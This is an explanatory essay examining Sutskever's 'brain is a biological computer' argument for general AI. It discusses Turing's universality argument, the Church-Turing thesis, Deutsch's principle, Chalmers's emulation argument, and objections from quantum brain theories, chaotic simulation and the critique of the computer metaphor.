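# Sutskever's "the brain is a biological computer" argument for general AI

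## What Sutskever said and what the argument assumes

In a speech at the University of Toronto on 6 June 2025, Ilya Sutskever argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will one day be able to do everything that people can do. He reasoned that the human brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer could do whatever a brain does. The mathematician Alan Turing had made a similar argument in 1951, but Sutskever's version was short and easy to repeat. Fifteen months after the speech, Afifi-Sabet (2026) presented Sutskever's conclusion to readers of the technology site TechRadar in *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*.

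Sutskever is a computer scientist who helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that won the field over to neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the brain's connected neurons). He also co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and became its chief scientist. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), the new company had a valuation of $32 billion in July 2026 but had released no notable model or research paper.

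### The speech

Sutskever gave the speech at the University of Toronto's spring convocation, where he received an honorary Doctor of Science. He already held three degrees from the university, including a doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (Kalvapalle, 2025). The university's ten-minute video is the primary record of the speech. The remarks on AI begin a little over three and a half minutes in, according to the editor Jim Shimabukuro, who transcribed extracts from the video.

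Sutskever said AI was already changing what it means to be a student and was beginning to change work in ways nobody could predict. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* quotes him calling current systems "evocative", in that they let people imagine what might come later, but also "so deficient". He predicted that AI would keep improving, "slowly but surely, or maybe not so slowly", until it could do "not just some" of the things people do, "but all of them".

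Sutskever told the graduates that "the brain is a biological computer" and asked why "the digital computer, a digital brain" could not do the same things. He called this the "one sentence summary" of his reasons for being so sure about general AI. He also said that whatever he or anyone in the hall could learn, "the AI could do as well".

The Decoder paraphrases Sutskever's estimate of the timing as three, five, maybe ten years. It reports that he stressed that the date was uncertain but treated the direction as clear. He expected progress to become extremely fast, at least for a while, once AI could do everything.

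The written versions of the speech differ in small ways that don't affect the argument. Shimabukuro has "all the things that we can do", while investingLive's *The creator of ChatGPT tells us what is coming next* (2025) has "all of the things". The Decoder includes a false start that the other two leave out.

Sutskever had said much of this before, at greater length than a convocation speech allowed. He used the phrase "digital brains" throughout his TED talk, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*. He also defended the comparison between brains and machines under questioning in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*

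### The terms

Computation means turning an input into an output according to a rule. A child adding two numbers on paper and a pocket calculator adding them on a chip are both computing, and they follow the same rule. It therefore makes sense to ask whether neurons and silicon could carry out the same computation.

A digital computer works step by step on discrete symbols, in practice zeros and ones, according to a stored program. Analogue computation uses physical quantities that vary continuously, such as voltages or waves. A slide rule, for example, multiplies numbers by adding lengths. The brain has features of both. A neuron either fires or does not, which looks digital, but the voltage inside it and the timing of its firing vary continuously.

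When Sutskever calls the brain a biological computer, he is taking the side of computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation carried out by the brain. This is a stronger claim than saying that a computer can model the brain. Forecasters model storms on computers without supposing that the storms are computing anything.

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, every intellectual task that people can. In the TED talk, Sutskever described it nearly the same way, as an AI that people can teach to do anything that he or someone else can do. He told Greenberg that he finds formal definitions of intelligence less useful than looking at what people can do and checking whether computers can do the same things. The argument is therefore about abilities, and a person could accept all of it without believing that the machine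 would be conscious.

Something is possible in principle if no law of physics or mathematics forbids it, regardless of the resources it would take or whether anyone knows how to do it. This can be a very weak claim. For example, mathematicians have proved that a neural network with one layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy if the layer is wide enough. But the width may have to grow exponentially with the size of the input. Sutskever mentioned this result in the 2022 interview but called it "not relevant to anything" because nobody could build such a network.

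### The argument in six steps

Sutskever's one sentence leaves a good deal out. Written in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The brain produces all human intellectual abilities.
2. What the brain does is computation.
3. A digital computer can carry out any computation that another computer can.
4. So some program would give a digital computer all those abilities.
5. People will find such a program and run it at a bearable cost.
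6. So the day will come when AI does everything that people can do.

Step 4 follows from steps 1 to 3. Step 6 follows from steps 4 and 5 together, but only for intellectual tasks. In the speech, Sutskever stated step 2 and the conclusion. He took step 1 for granted, implied steps 3 and 4 by asking why a digital computer could not do the same things, and did not state step 5.

Step 1 is the least disputed. Few scientists would disagree with Sutskever's statement in the TED talk that the brain is the seat of human intelligence. But he promised more than intellectual abilities. "All the things that we can do" include laying bricks, lifting a patient out of bed and playing the violin, which require a body as well as a brain. A bricklayer whose spinal cord is severed still knows how to lay bricks but can't do it. A digital brain would need hands, sensors and a portable power supply, and the comparison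 with the biological brain gives no reason to think that engineers can make good ones. Strictly, then, the argument supports general AI but not a machine that can do every human job.

Greenberg raised a different point about bodies, that an AI might have to live in the world and act on it to learn what people learn. Sutskever allowed that this might be so, since humans have bodies and are the only example of intelligence to go by. But he bet that a body is not necessary, because the vast amount of data on the internet could make up for not having one, though he saw some chance that a body would make things a lot easier. His answer concerns how a mind gets its abilities and does not address the earlier point about bricks.

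The learning version of the claim helps with another gap in step 1. A brain that grew up without teachers, books or other people could not do algebra, so in a sense the brain alone produces only the capacity to learn it. A program with the same capacity could learn from the same books, and nobody would have to build in each human skill separately.

Step 2 is the argument's main philosophical claim, and Sutskever asserted it without defending it. He uses the word "computer" broadly. In the 2022 interview he described a neural network as "a certain kind of parallel computer which can program itself", meaning that it does many small calculations at once and that training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of its connections. In this sense it is natural to call the brain a computer too. But using the word this broadly makes step 3 harder to accept, even as it makes step 2 easier. A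 digital computer with the right program and enough memory and time can imitate any other digital computer, a property called universality. If the brain is a computer only in the broad sense, and some of what it does is analogue, universality does not directly apply to it. The argument then also requires that a digital machine can imitate the analogue part closely enough, which critics dispute.

Sutskever had an answer to this in 2022, although he didn't repeat it in Toronto. Greenberg asked whether artificial networks and brains have enough in common to rule out a difference in kind. "I think we can't be sure," Sutskever replied. He then described a neuroscience paper in which researchers took the most sophisticated model of a single biological neuron they could find and trained an artificial network to copy it. By his account, a network of about 100,000 connections did this very well. Replacing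 every neuron in a brain with such a network would produce one enormous artificial network that behaves much as the brain does. Sutskever suggested the name "universal simulation" for the general idea that groups of artificial neurons can organise themselves to perform whatever special operation intelligence may turn out to need.

The reasoning is attractive because it makes the difference between real and artificial neurons a matter of computing power rather than of kind. But a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so imitating each with 100,000 connections would take about 8.6 × 10¹⁵ connections. That is about 50,000 times as many as the 175 billion in GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that the two men were discussing. Sutskever accepted this and said that if real neurons are this complicated, human-level intelligence will take more computing power than one might guess. His example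 also has a weakness, because the small network copied a model of a neuron and would lack anything important in living tissue that the model leaves out.

Step 4 is the claim that a suitable program exists, which does not mean that anyone could write it. Sutskever thinks nobody could write one by hand. He told Greenberg that programming even GPT-3's abilities directly would be "really impossible", and that the only way to get them into a computer is to build a neural network and train it. So the "program" in step 4 is most likely a very long list of connection strengths that training would have to find.

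### The question form and the missing step

Sutskever put the heart of his case as a question, asking why a digital computer can't do the same things. This leaves it to the doubter to name an obstacle, and if the doubter can't, the claim seems to stand. That is reasonable enough for step 3, at least for digital computation, because universality is an established result and anyone who thinks the brain is an exception should give a reason. It is less reasonable for step 2. Nobody yet knows in detail how the brain produces thought, so the fact that no one can name an obstacle is weak evidence that there is none. It does not work for step 5, because a person who predicts an invention has to give some ground for expecting it, and a doubter need not show that it will never arrive.

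Sutskever had argued in the same way in 2022. When Greenberg raised the complaint that neural networks cannot do symbolic reasoning (reasoning by explicit rules, as in algebra), Sutskever replied that the brain is a neural network and reasons perfectly well, so why shouldn't an artificial one? He had evidence to support the argument then, because researchers had recently found that GPT-3 did much better on problems such as mathematics when asked to write out its reasoning step by step. He offered the graduates in Toronto no such evidence, and The Decoder remarked that he relied on his own intuition instead of technical details and scientific facts. That description of the speech is fair, and Sutskever might not have minded it, since he advised his listeners to use the best AI available and see what it could do because "you get an intuition" that way.

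Sutskever offers little support for step 5, even intuitively. He said that AI will keep getting better, which is a forecast rather than a reason, and in the TED talk he said only that the day will come as researchers and engineers keep working. But something can exist mathematically and still be out of reach. Mathematicians have proved that chess has a perfect strategy, one that guarantees the best result either side can force, but nobody has found it because there are far too many possible games to search. The Decoder notes that by the end of 2024 Sutskever himself was saying that building ever larger models had reached its limits and that the field needed new approaches. His company exists to find them, so he also has a commercial interest in step 5 being true, which is a reason to look for other support for it.

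The dates also depend on step 5. Steps 1 to 4 contain no dates, and if they are true now, they were also true in 1951, when a computer filled a room. The three, five or ten years can only be Sutskever's judgement of how quickly research will go, and the comparison with the brain doesn't support them. Five months after the speech, he gave "five to twenty" years for AI that learns as people do and goes on to surpass them, in an interview cited in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*.

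## Turing's argument and the modern case for it

Alan Turing made nearly the same argument 74 years before Sutskever, in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He acknowledged that most scientists thought the phrase "mechanical brain" a newspaper stunt, but said he thought it not altogether unreasonable. He argued that if real brains are "a sort of machine", then a suitably programmed digital computer will behave like a brain.

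Turing's argument covers steps 2 to 4 of Sutskever's and rests on universality, the ability of a digital computer to imitate other machines.

### How one machine imitates another

Turing had explained universality more fully a year earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). His example was a wheel with three positions. The wheel clicks round to the next position once a second unless someone stops it with a lever, and a lamp lights when it is in one of the positions. A small table describes everything the machine can do.

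| Position now | Next position, lever off | Next position, lever on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | dark |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | dark |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | lit |

A digital computer can imitate this machine without having a wheel or a lamp. It stores the table and a number for the wheel's position. Each second it checks the lever, looks up the next position, replaces the stored number and prints "dark" or "lit". Suppose the wheel starts at position 1 and the lever is off for two seconds, on for one and then off for one. The stored number becomes 2, 3, 3 and 1, and the computer prints dark, lit, lit, dark. The real lamp would go through the same sequence, so nobody could tell from a record of it which machine had produced it.

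A programmer can make a computer imitate a different machine by changing the table, without changing the computer. The other machine can itself be a digital computer, because that too moves between definite states by fixed rules. Its full table would be impractically long, since Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 10^50,000 possible states. But the imitating computer can store the other machine's instructions instead and work out each entry as needed. A laptop can run games written for an old console this way.

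Turing admitted that no real machine is strictly discrete. "Everything really moves continuously", he wrote, and even a light switch passes through positions between on and off. Treating such machines as discrete works because the in-between positions don't affect what the machine does. This does not establish whether the same is true of neurons.

### What Turing said could be challenged

Turing told his listeners that they could reasonably challenge several of his assumptions. One was that the brain is more like a calculator than a bulldozer. A computer can replace a machine that takes in data and prints results, but it cannot shift earth. He thought this limit was harmless because he was speaking of brains "rather than of feet or jaws". Sutskever's argument has the same limit, so it does not cover physical work such as bricklaying.

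Turing's argument also requires the brain's behaviour to be predictable by calculation, at least in principle. He acknowledged that nobody knew how to do the calculation, and that the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy made it impossible even in theory. He did not answer Eddington directly, but a fairly good answer is that an imitation does not have to predict what one particular brain will do next. If chance plays a part in thinking, a computer with a source of randomness could make its choices with the same probabilities, and would then behave as that brain might have behaved. Turing did suggest giving a computer a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but his purpose was to make it seem to have free will.

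The computer also needs enough storage and speed. Turing thought that existing machines might be fast enough but needed far more storage, "at least a hundred times" that of the Manchester Computer. In 1950 he had put that machine's capacity at 165,000 binary digits, and a hundred times that is about two megabytes. The neuron-by-neuron replacement that Sutskever described in 2022 would need some 500 million times as much, even at one binary digit per connection. Turing's guess was probably far too low, but his reasoning still holds with a bigger number. He pointed out that imitating a more complicated brain takes a larger computer, not a more complicated one, because the extra complication goes into the program.

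Nobody knew how to write that program. Turing compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to put on it. He agreed that this was the wisest ground for objecting to the term "electronic brain". He was inclined to believe that someone would find the program, and thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that it would be extremely hard to tell from a person. He offered little more support for step 5 than Sutskever did, but he told his audience that this was his opinion and left "plenty of room for others". He also expected the work to resemble teaching, which is closer to how engineers now train neural networks than to the programming of his day.

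### Mechanical procedures and physical systems

Some writers think that the predictability assumption needs no defence, because the Church–Turing thesis guarantees that a computer can simulate a brain. The thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church arrived at independently in the 1930s, is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a table of rules, like the wheel's, and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes symbols.

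A "mechanical" procedure, in this sense, consists of a finite number of exact instructions and reaches its result in a finite number of steps. A person can carry it out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example. Turing had in mind the clerks, then called computers, who did such work for businesses and governments.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland warns against extending the thesis from what a clerk can calculate to what a physical object can do. One of his examples is John Searle, a critic of the idea that computers can think, who wrote in 1992 that given Church's thesis "it follows trivially" that a digital computer can simulate the brain. Copeland replies that Church's and Turing's arguments were about human calculation and do not support that conclusion. Piccinini (2007),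 in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, also finds that the thesis does not support computationalism, which he treats as an empirical hypothesis.

Logic alone doesn't rule out machines that can compute things no ordinary Turing machine can. Copeland describes an imaginary Turing machine that completes each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step takes one second, the machine finishes infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could then find out whether any given program ever stops, which no ordinary Turing machine can do for every program. Presumably nobody will ever build such a machine, but the reason would be physical. The argument about brains therefore depends on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.

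The physicist David Deutsch proposed a version of this claim in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that could exist with finite resources. If so, it can simulate a brain, whether or not neurons follow anything like a clerk's instructions. This answers Copeland's complaint, because the premise is now about physical systems in general. It also answers Eddington's worry, because Deutsch defined a perfect simulation as one that gives every possible outcome the same probability as the original does.

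Deutsch's universal computer is a quantum computer, which exploits the behaviour of matter at very small scales. An ordinary Turing machine fails his test in classical physics, where quantities vary continuously and a system has more possible states than a Turing machine has possible inputs. He proved that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any system whose states quantum theory can describe with a finite number of dimensions. He also gave a reason to think real objects are like this. According to the physics of black holes, the number of distinguishable states inside a closed surface is finite and depends on the surface's area. For a sphere the size of a human head, his formula gives roughly e to the power 10⁶⁸, which is finite but too large to be of practical help to an engineer.

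Sutskever spoke of a digital computer, so it matters that Deutsch's machine can calculate only the functions that a Turing machine can, though it is faster on certain tasks. For an ordinary computer, Copeland replaces perfect simulation with simulation to any chosen accuracy. That seems to be enough for the argument about brains, since two people can both learn algebra even though their brains differ in many details. Turing argued similarly in 1950 when he replied to the objection that the nervous system is continuous.

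Deutsch's principle is a widely held conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Wolpert (2024), for instance, uses the physical thesis to link computer science and physics in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*. But Copeland calls even the approximate version an open question, and the critics Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object to the principle. Deutsch himself wrote in 1985 that whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. He was less cautious later. In an essay quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he says that he "proved" the universality of computation in the 1980s, though he had proved only that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. In a passage on the Oxford Martin School website, he concludes from this universality that general AI "must be possible".

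Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* gives a reason nobody has derived the principle from the laws of physics: physicists don't yet have all of those laws. They don't know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, so it is unclear whether a computer could simulate the evaporation of a black hole. This gap probably matters little for brains, which are made of ordinary atoms at body temperature. Supporters can give up the claim about every physical system and keep the one about brains. An opponent then has to argue that the brain depends on some unusual physics, as the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose does. However, the principle doesn't limit how much time or memory a simulation would need, since Deutsch adds "provided it is given enough time and memory".

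### Chalmers's emulation argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the case more carefully than Turing or Sutskever did, and called it the emulation argument. He defined emulating a brain as simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human.

(i) The human brain is a machine.

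(ii) Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.

(iii) If we emulate it, there will be AI.

(iv) So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

In premise (i), a machine is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Chalmers argues that every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be one. This claim is weaker than Sutskever's "biological computer", and so harder to reject, because a heart is a machine in Chalmers's sense even if it computes nothing. The philosopher J. R. Lucas did reject it, arguing from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine.

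Chalmers supports premise (ii) in two ways. First, he argues that if a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, it can emulate any machine made of them. This is the physical thesis again, and it supports only the claim that emulation is possible in principle. Second, he points out that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no sign of a limit. This bears on what people will achieve, but it is an extrapolation, and he noted that most neuroscientists seemed to find the published dates for emulating a whole brain too optimistic.

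Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that a computational machine could ever emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that his conclusion doesn't require a computational machine. If the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers might build an artificial system that uses the same processes. Sutskever can't use this answer without changing his claim, because he said that a digital computer would emulate human thought.

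Searle and the philosopher Ned Block make the usual objection to premise (iii), that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. Sutskever's argument is also about abilities, so he can give the same reply.

Chalmers is more guarded than Sutskever about the conclusion. His "defeaters" are things that would stop people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research, and "before long" means within centuries. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Still, he gives a definite method for step 5, which the Toronto speech did not. People could copy a brain without first working out how it thinks. Sutskever plans to train networks, so emulation would be a fallback for him.

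### Hassabis and the search for an exception

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, defends the physical premise in the laboratory's podcast episode *The future of intelligence* (late 2025). He says that nobody has found anything non-computable in the universe "so far". He guesses that Turing machines might be able to model everything in it, and he is working on that basis "until physics shows me otherwise". He accepts that if Penrose is right about quantum effects in the brain, classical machines (those that are not quantum computers) will never have whatever those effects provide.

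Demis Hassabis told the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025 that he was betting against Roger Penrose's view that the brain relies on quantum effects. Hassabis said that Penrose had worked with good neuroscientists to look for quantum mechanisms in the brain, but as far as he knew they had found nothing convincing. Hassabis concluded that the brain mostly does classical computing, which a classical computer could mimic. He left open whether the feeling of consciousness might depend on what a system is made of.

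The lack of a known exception is some evidence, but weaker than it seems, because a non-computable process in nature might be hard to recognise. Deutsch observed that there are infinitely many possible programs, so no experiment could show directly that none of them simulates a given system. The nearest known cases come from mathematics. Copeland cites work by Toby Cubitt and colleagues, who proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system in a certain class of idealised quantum materials, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Cubitt concedes that the models are somewhat artificial, and nothing connects them with brains.

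Walczak, in *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, complains that the word "computable" hides many assumptions in debates about AI. Hassabis does conflate the claim that a classical computer could simulate nature at all with the claim that it could do so efficiently. His evidence is mostly for efficiency. An average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to check, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the right one in seconds after learning from about 150,000 known structures. He conjectures that natural systems in general have patterns that a neural network can learn. If that holds for brains, step 5 becomes much more plausible, because the amount of computation needed might be feasible. But AlphaFold had many solved examples to learn from and a clear test of success, and nobody has anything comparable for the inner workings of a whole brain.

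### The brain as an existence proof

A weaker form of the argument avoids most of these disputes. In Hassabis and Manyika's published conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Hassabis calls the human brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. An existence proof gives an example of something to show that it is possible. The brain is a physical object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so matter can be generally intelligent while using little power.

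This form keeps step 1, because it still requires that the brain produce human abilities. It drops step 2, because the brain shows that matter can have those abilities whether or not the brain computes. It also drops step 3, because it makes no claim about what digital computers can imitate. It replaces step 4 with the weaker claim that some artificial arrangement of matter could have the same abilities. Copeland's warning and the doubts about Deutsch's principle therefore don't affect this form, and even Penrose could accept it.

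The conclusion is then weaker too. The artificial system might have to be a quantum device or a culture of living neurons, and it might be no faster or easier to copy than a person. Similarly, birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not that a steam engine could power it, and inventors who tried steam engines found them too heavy. Anyone arguing for Sutskever's "digital brain" still has to defend steps 2 to 4 or find other evidence that digital computers can do what the brain does.

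Step 5 remains in both forms of the argument. Someone still has to find the right arrangement and be able to afford it, and a working example does not show how to build another. Hassabis is as confident as anyone about what computers can model, but he calls it "an open empirical question" whether making present models larger will be enough.

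## Whether a digital computer can do what a brain does

Critics of steps 2 and 3 say that the brain is not a computer, or that no digital computer can do what the brain does. Even if the brain is not a computer, a digital computer might still be able to do what it does.

### Quantum effects

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, replied to Sutskever that the brain is "more like a quantum orchestra". His theory with Penrose, called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), concerns microtubules, hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Their walls consist of tubulin, a protein that can change shape. Hameroff and Penrose propose that tubulin in neurons can enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines two shapes, and that many tubulins together act as a quantum computer. In their theory, gravity eventually makes the superposition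 collapse into one shape or the other, and these collapses contribute to thought.

Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. Engineers cool and shield quantum computers to slow it down, but the brain is warm and wet, which speeds it up.

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) estimated how long a superposition could last in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions (charged atoms) cross its membrane. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have all those ions inside and outside the cell at once, and a single collision between one of them and another ion or a water molecule would end the superposition. A superposition of one ion might last 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so one of a million ions would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules he calculated 10⁻¹³ seconds. Brain processes take between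 a thousandth and a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer than even the microtubule superposition would last.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, accepted Tegmark's decoherence time for neurons, which Orch OR does not rely on, but said that he had analysed the wrong model of a microtubule. He had assumed that the superposed states lie at least 24 nanometres apart. In Orch OR they are separated by about the width of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times less, and superpositions with smaller separations last longer. With this and other corrections, they calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds for microtubules. They then supposed that a gel of actin, another protein, surrounds and shields bundles of microtubules, which raised the figure to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds. They also noted that Tegmark's formula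 predicts faster decoherence at lower temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe.

That last complaint is fair, though Tegmark used the formula only at body temperature. The rejoinder's longest times depend on shielding that it proposed but did not measure. Even a tenth of a second may be too short. By the rejoinder's own estimate, gravity would take half a second to collapse a superposition of a billion tubulins, so collapse within a tenth of a second would require about five times as many. *Quantum Models of Mind*, another comparison, gives 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, depending on how the microtubule interacts with its surroundings. These estimates differ by up to fifteen powers of ten, so only experiments are likely to settle the matter.

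The sceptics probably have the better case for now. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) calls large-scale quantum coherence in the brain very implausible because of decoherence. The review *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) is more favourable to the idea that quantum mechanics matters somewhere in biology, but it also reports objections to Orch OR's account of how tubulin changes shape.

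Even if Hameroff is right about the microtubules, a digital computer can still simulate a finite quantum system, but in general it has to store 2ⁿ numbers to describe n two-state parts. Fifty parts need about 10¹⁵ numbers, and 300 need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could simulate a billion tubulins exactly by this method. If thinking required that much quantum computation, engineers would have to build quantum computers, and Sutskever's "digital brain" would be possible only in principle.

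To refute step 3 completely, Hameroff needs Penrose's further claim that the brain does something no classical or quantum computer can calculate. Ordinary quantum theory includes no such process, so Penrose looks to a new theory of gravity and wave-function collapse. He bases his belief that human understanding is non-computable mainly on Gödel's theorem, and Turing had discussed an argument of this type in his 1950 paper.

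Turing put the objection in terms of machines that answer yes-or-no questions. For any such machine, one can describe another machine and ask whether it will ever answer "yes" to anything. With a suitable description, the first machine will answer wrongly or never answer, while a person can see that its answer is wrong. This seems to give people an ability that machines lack. Turing replied that nobody had proved people free of similar limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to feel very superior. He added that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all of them, since another machine may answer that question correctly. This is a good reply, because Penrose needs people to be reliable on every question of this kind, and sometimes being cleverer than a particular machine doesn't show that they are.

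### Brain waves and chaos

Earl Miller, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the brain does compute, but partly with waves. He, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy published the theory in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in 2026. According to The Picower Institute, where they work, large groups of neurons firing in rhythm produce waves that travel across the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Slower alpha and beta waves represent memories and goals, and act as moving stencils that control where and when faster gamma waves can process sensory information. Waves add or cancel where they meet, and Miller's group regards this as analogue computation, with many sums going on at once.

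Miller calls this a theory and says his lab still has to look for direct evidence of the analogue computations. If he finds it, he will have supported step 2 in the broad sense in which Sutskever uses the word "computer", but he won't have shown that a digital machine can't do the same sums. A recording studio mixes songs digitally by measuring each sound wave at short intervals and adding the numbers. A compact disc stores 44,100 measurements a second, and gamma waves have only about 30 to 100 cycles a second. The waves may well do the work with far less energy than a digital computer would need, but that affects how practical it is to imitate a brain more than whether it is possible.

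Chaos makes the objection harder to answer. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this in 1961 when he restarted a weather simulation from rounded numbers and got entirely different weather. Digital computers round numbers all the time, so if the brain is chaotic, they might be unable to simulate it accurately. Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, makes this case using the work of Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London and a past co-author of his. Highfield mainly argues against the idea of digital consciousness, but he also warns against assuming that digital computation can reproduce everything a brain does.

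Coveney and two colleagues studied a simple chaotic rule, which is to multiply a number between 0 and 1 by a constant, keep only the part after the decimal point, and repeat. If the constant is 2, mathematicians call the rule the doubling map. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, then 0.6 (from 1.6) and 0.2 again (from 1.2). The true values repeat this cycle of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 forever, but the values from a computer using standard 64-bit arithmetic do not.

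| Doublings | True value | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 (to 16 decimal places) |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.40625 |
| 51 | 0.8 | 0.8125 |
| 52 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| 53 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 54 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 55 | 0.8 | 0 |

If a computer starts with 0.1 and keeps doubling it, dropping any binary digit that crosses to the left of the point, it eventually reaches 0 and stays there. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011…, with digits that never end, so the computer has to cut them off when it stores the number. Each doubling then moves the stored digits one place to the left, until all the 1s have been dropped. *When Chaos Meets Computers* (Li, 2018) shows that this takes e + (52 − i) doublings, where the leading 1 is in place e after the point and i is the position of the last 1, counting from zero at the right-hand end of the stored digits. For 0.1, e is 4 and i is 1, which gives 55. A starting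 number picked at random lasts about 53 doublings on average. The doublings introduce no rounding errors, so more careful arithmetic would not help, and storing more digits would only delay the zero.

The programmer can easily avoid this particular failure by storing 0.1 as the fraction 1/10, and the computer then gets every value right. Fractions won't work for most starting numbers, which are irrational and have endless digits with no repeating pattern, but an analogue device can't follow those either. If noise disturbs a voltage by one part in a million, 20 doublings make the error as big as the whole range. Neurons are noisy too, so a brain that started twice from almost the same state would not follow the same path.

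Turing anticipated the objection in 1950. He said that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", and that a small error about the size of one nerve impulse could make a large difference to the size of the next. He replied with the example of the differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print for pi, but it could give the right sort of answer, for example by choosing among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Someone who saw only the printed answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

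Turing's reply requires the computer to get the frequencies right, and Coveney's newer work shows that it can fail. In *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) followed every possible starting number through four chaotic rules, at levels of precision up to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding makes separate paths merge permanently. Under one rule, the logistic map, a billion possible values shrank to fewer than a million after 100 steps. With evenly spread starting values, the error in the averages fell to its lowest after 95 steps and then grew to about 200 times that level. Random rounding helped in some cases and made the results worse in others.

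However, the same results suggest how to get good statistics from an imperfect machine. Ah-Weng and Coveney recommend many short runs over one long one. They also note that low-precision arithmetic has worked well in weather and climate models, perhaps because systems with many variables have more states. A brain has many variables too, and sensory input and its own noise keep disturbing it. A simulated brain could have both input and noise. The doubling map has neither, and it loses information only by running out of digits, so it is a poor guide to how a simulated brain would fail.

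A digital simulation of a brain would have to round some values, but the brain's abilities should survive some rounding because they already survive a lot of disturbance. A person can add 34 and 57 and get 91 when tired, after coffee or with a fever, even though the brain is in a different state each time. If intelligence depended on following one exact path through a chaotic system, any slight disturbance would destroy it.

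### The computer as a metaphor

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects that step 2 mistakes a useful simplification for a fact. She began her career building computational models of cells in the visual system, and her 2024 book, *The Brain Abstracted*, is about how neuroscientists simplify. In Cooperrider's interview *Why the brain is not a computer* (2026), she discusses three of their strategies: analogy, describing things mathematically, and explaining wholes by their parts. Calling the brain a computer is an analogy. It lets scientists ignore most of the living tissue and study the rest as information processing. People may then forget what the analogy leaves out, and conclude that machines are close to being conscious or that mind uploading will soon be possible.

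Leo Kozachkov, a computational neuroscientist, called artificial neural networks "huge simplifications" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Real neurons come in many types and form thousands of connections each, and a changing mixture of molecules controls how they behave.

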